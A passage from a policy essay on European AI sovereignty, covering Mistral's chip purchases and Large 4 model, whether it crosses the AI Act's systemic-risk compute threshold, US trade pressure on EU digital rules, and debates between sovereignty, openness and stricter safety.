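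Chips are the weak point. In March Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*), about a seventh of the number in one large gigafactory. The US could restrict future sales of such chips, and Mistral has no European supplier of comparable ones. Still, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on an API. A developer can end API access in minutes, but chips already in a French data centre keep working, which would give Europe time to respond.

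In October Mistral launched a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, and promised to publish the parameters by the end of the month. Mistral compares the model with the strongest open models in the world and ranks it well above any other open-weight model from Europe or the US. The company claims to beat closed frontier models only in some areas, such as locating objects in pictures. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, nevertheless said it would catch up with the American leaders within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). That would be remarkable for a company with so much less computing power, though better algorithms can partly make up the difference.

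Mistral has mostly lobbied for lighter rules on models. In 2023 it opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead. The final AI Act kept the duties but exempted open-source developers from some of them. In February 2024, weeks after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and offered Mistral's models on its cloud. The deal angered some members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American companies.

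Mistral later joined the campaign to pause the Act, but it also signed the Code of Practice. These positions can be consistent, because a company can dislike a law and still prefer the most predictable way of complying with it, especially if it sells to banks and governments.

### Where the two aims conflict

The Act's duties depend on the model, not on the developer's nationality. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so the usual approximation of training compute uses the smaller number. The model would reach the systemic-risk threshold with about 34 trillion tokens of training data:

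6 × (49 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

A far smaller model in the Commission's sample was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Large 4 could well be above the threshold. Mistral has enough hardware to exceed it. Even if its 13,800 new chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days.

Above the threshold, Mistral would lose the open-source exemption and take on the systemic-risk duties, which are harder to meet for an open-weight model. It could argue that Large 4 is not among the most advanced models, but that argument gets weaker as Mistral approaches the frontier.

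The EU could help Mistral by raising the threshold, but that would also free many American models from the duties. An exemption only for European companies would be worse, because it would confirm the American complaint that the rules discriminate, and a model that helps someone attack a hospital is equally dangerous wherever it was developed.

The aims also conflict when European companies choose a supplier. A start-up that cannot afford American models, or worries about losing access to them, may use Chinese open-weight models instead. That protects it from an American order to cut off access, but the AI Office has less influence over Chinese developers, and a start-up that builds on Qwen does not give Mistral the revenue it needs to catch up.

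### Where they support each other

Some EU rules that constrain foreign companies also create opportunities for European ones, without any public spending. If Google has to open Android to rival assistants, Mistral's assistant can do more on most European phones. Rules that make it easier to leave Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud should help European cloud companies.

Safety rules can help in public purchasing. A ministry that wants to buy a model cannot easily test whether it resists attacks or could help criminals. If all developers have to run such tests and the AI Office checks their work, a careful developer does not lose the contract to a careless one with lower costs. This benefit is mostly potential for now, because most of the results are confidential.

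European alternatives would also make the rules easier to enforce. The Commission would hesitate to remove an American model if hospitals and power companies had nothing to replace it with. A good European model would make the Commission's threat to remove one more believable, even if it were not the best in the world.

### American pressure on EU rules

The United States treats EU digital rules partly as a trade issue. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December, less than two weeks after the Commission fined X, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The US also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

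This pressure has had some effect, but it has not clearly changed any existing EU law on AI or online platforms. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network fees, which would have made large online services pay telecom companies. This was a real concession, but network fees were still only an idea. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed fining Google because of the trade talks, but it imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days.

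The Commission has since fined Google again, designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Late standards and lobbying by European companies are enough to explain the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, even though the delay is the most plausible example of a concession to Trump. The Next Web likewise attributes the loosening of the Act to concerns about competitiveness.

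It is harder to know whether fear of retaliation has reduced fines or prevented some investigations. The fines against Google in July 2026 were far below the maximum, which could reflect trade worries or the facts of the case. McNeil reports that recent large fines have still irritated Trump, so any restraint has not earned the EU much goodwill.

The EU has also tried to persuade the US government to agree on global AI rules. It had no success with Trump, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a new opening for talks with American legislators but did not expect quick results.

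### Sovereignty, openness or stricter safety

Supporters of technological sovereignty want Europe to own more of the technology it depends on. Von der Leyen has called European AI "essential for our future independence", and Sioli told the July hearing that the issue concerned security as well as competition. The American order gave them their best evidence so far. They have not shown that Europe can afford independence at every level, from chips to applications. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) describes the gigafactories as a way to gain independence from non-European governments, but the sites will be full of American chips.

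Advocates of openness would rely less on matching American spending. Open Future, a European organisation that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, questions the assumption that European companies, researchers and public bodies will need such enormous sites. It warns that building them first pushes European AI towards the kind that needs them. The warning is fair, because many useful applications run on small models. But small models would not have found the flaws that Mythos found, and publishing the parameters of a model that can find them would help attackers too.

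Safety campaigners want the EU to use the powers it already has. November's open letter also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Many of the risks do cross borders, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But these proposals would do more to restrain dangerous models than to give Europe access to useful ones.

The EU could address much of the concern about sovereignty without catching up with the US, by making sure that hospitals, banks and public offices can switch within days to an open-weight model running on computers in Europe. This would require enough chips, regular practice and a good model, though not the best in the world. The gigafactory contracts already give public authorities a guaranteed share of computing time, some of which they could reserve for emergencies. The EU would still need agreements with American developers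 to get the most capable tools for finding security flaws, and those developers would still need permission from the US government.
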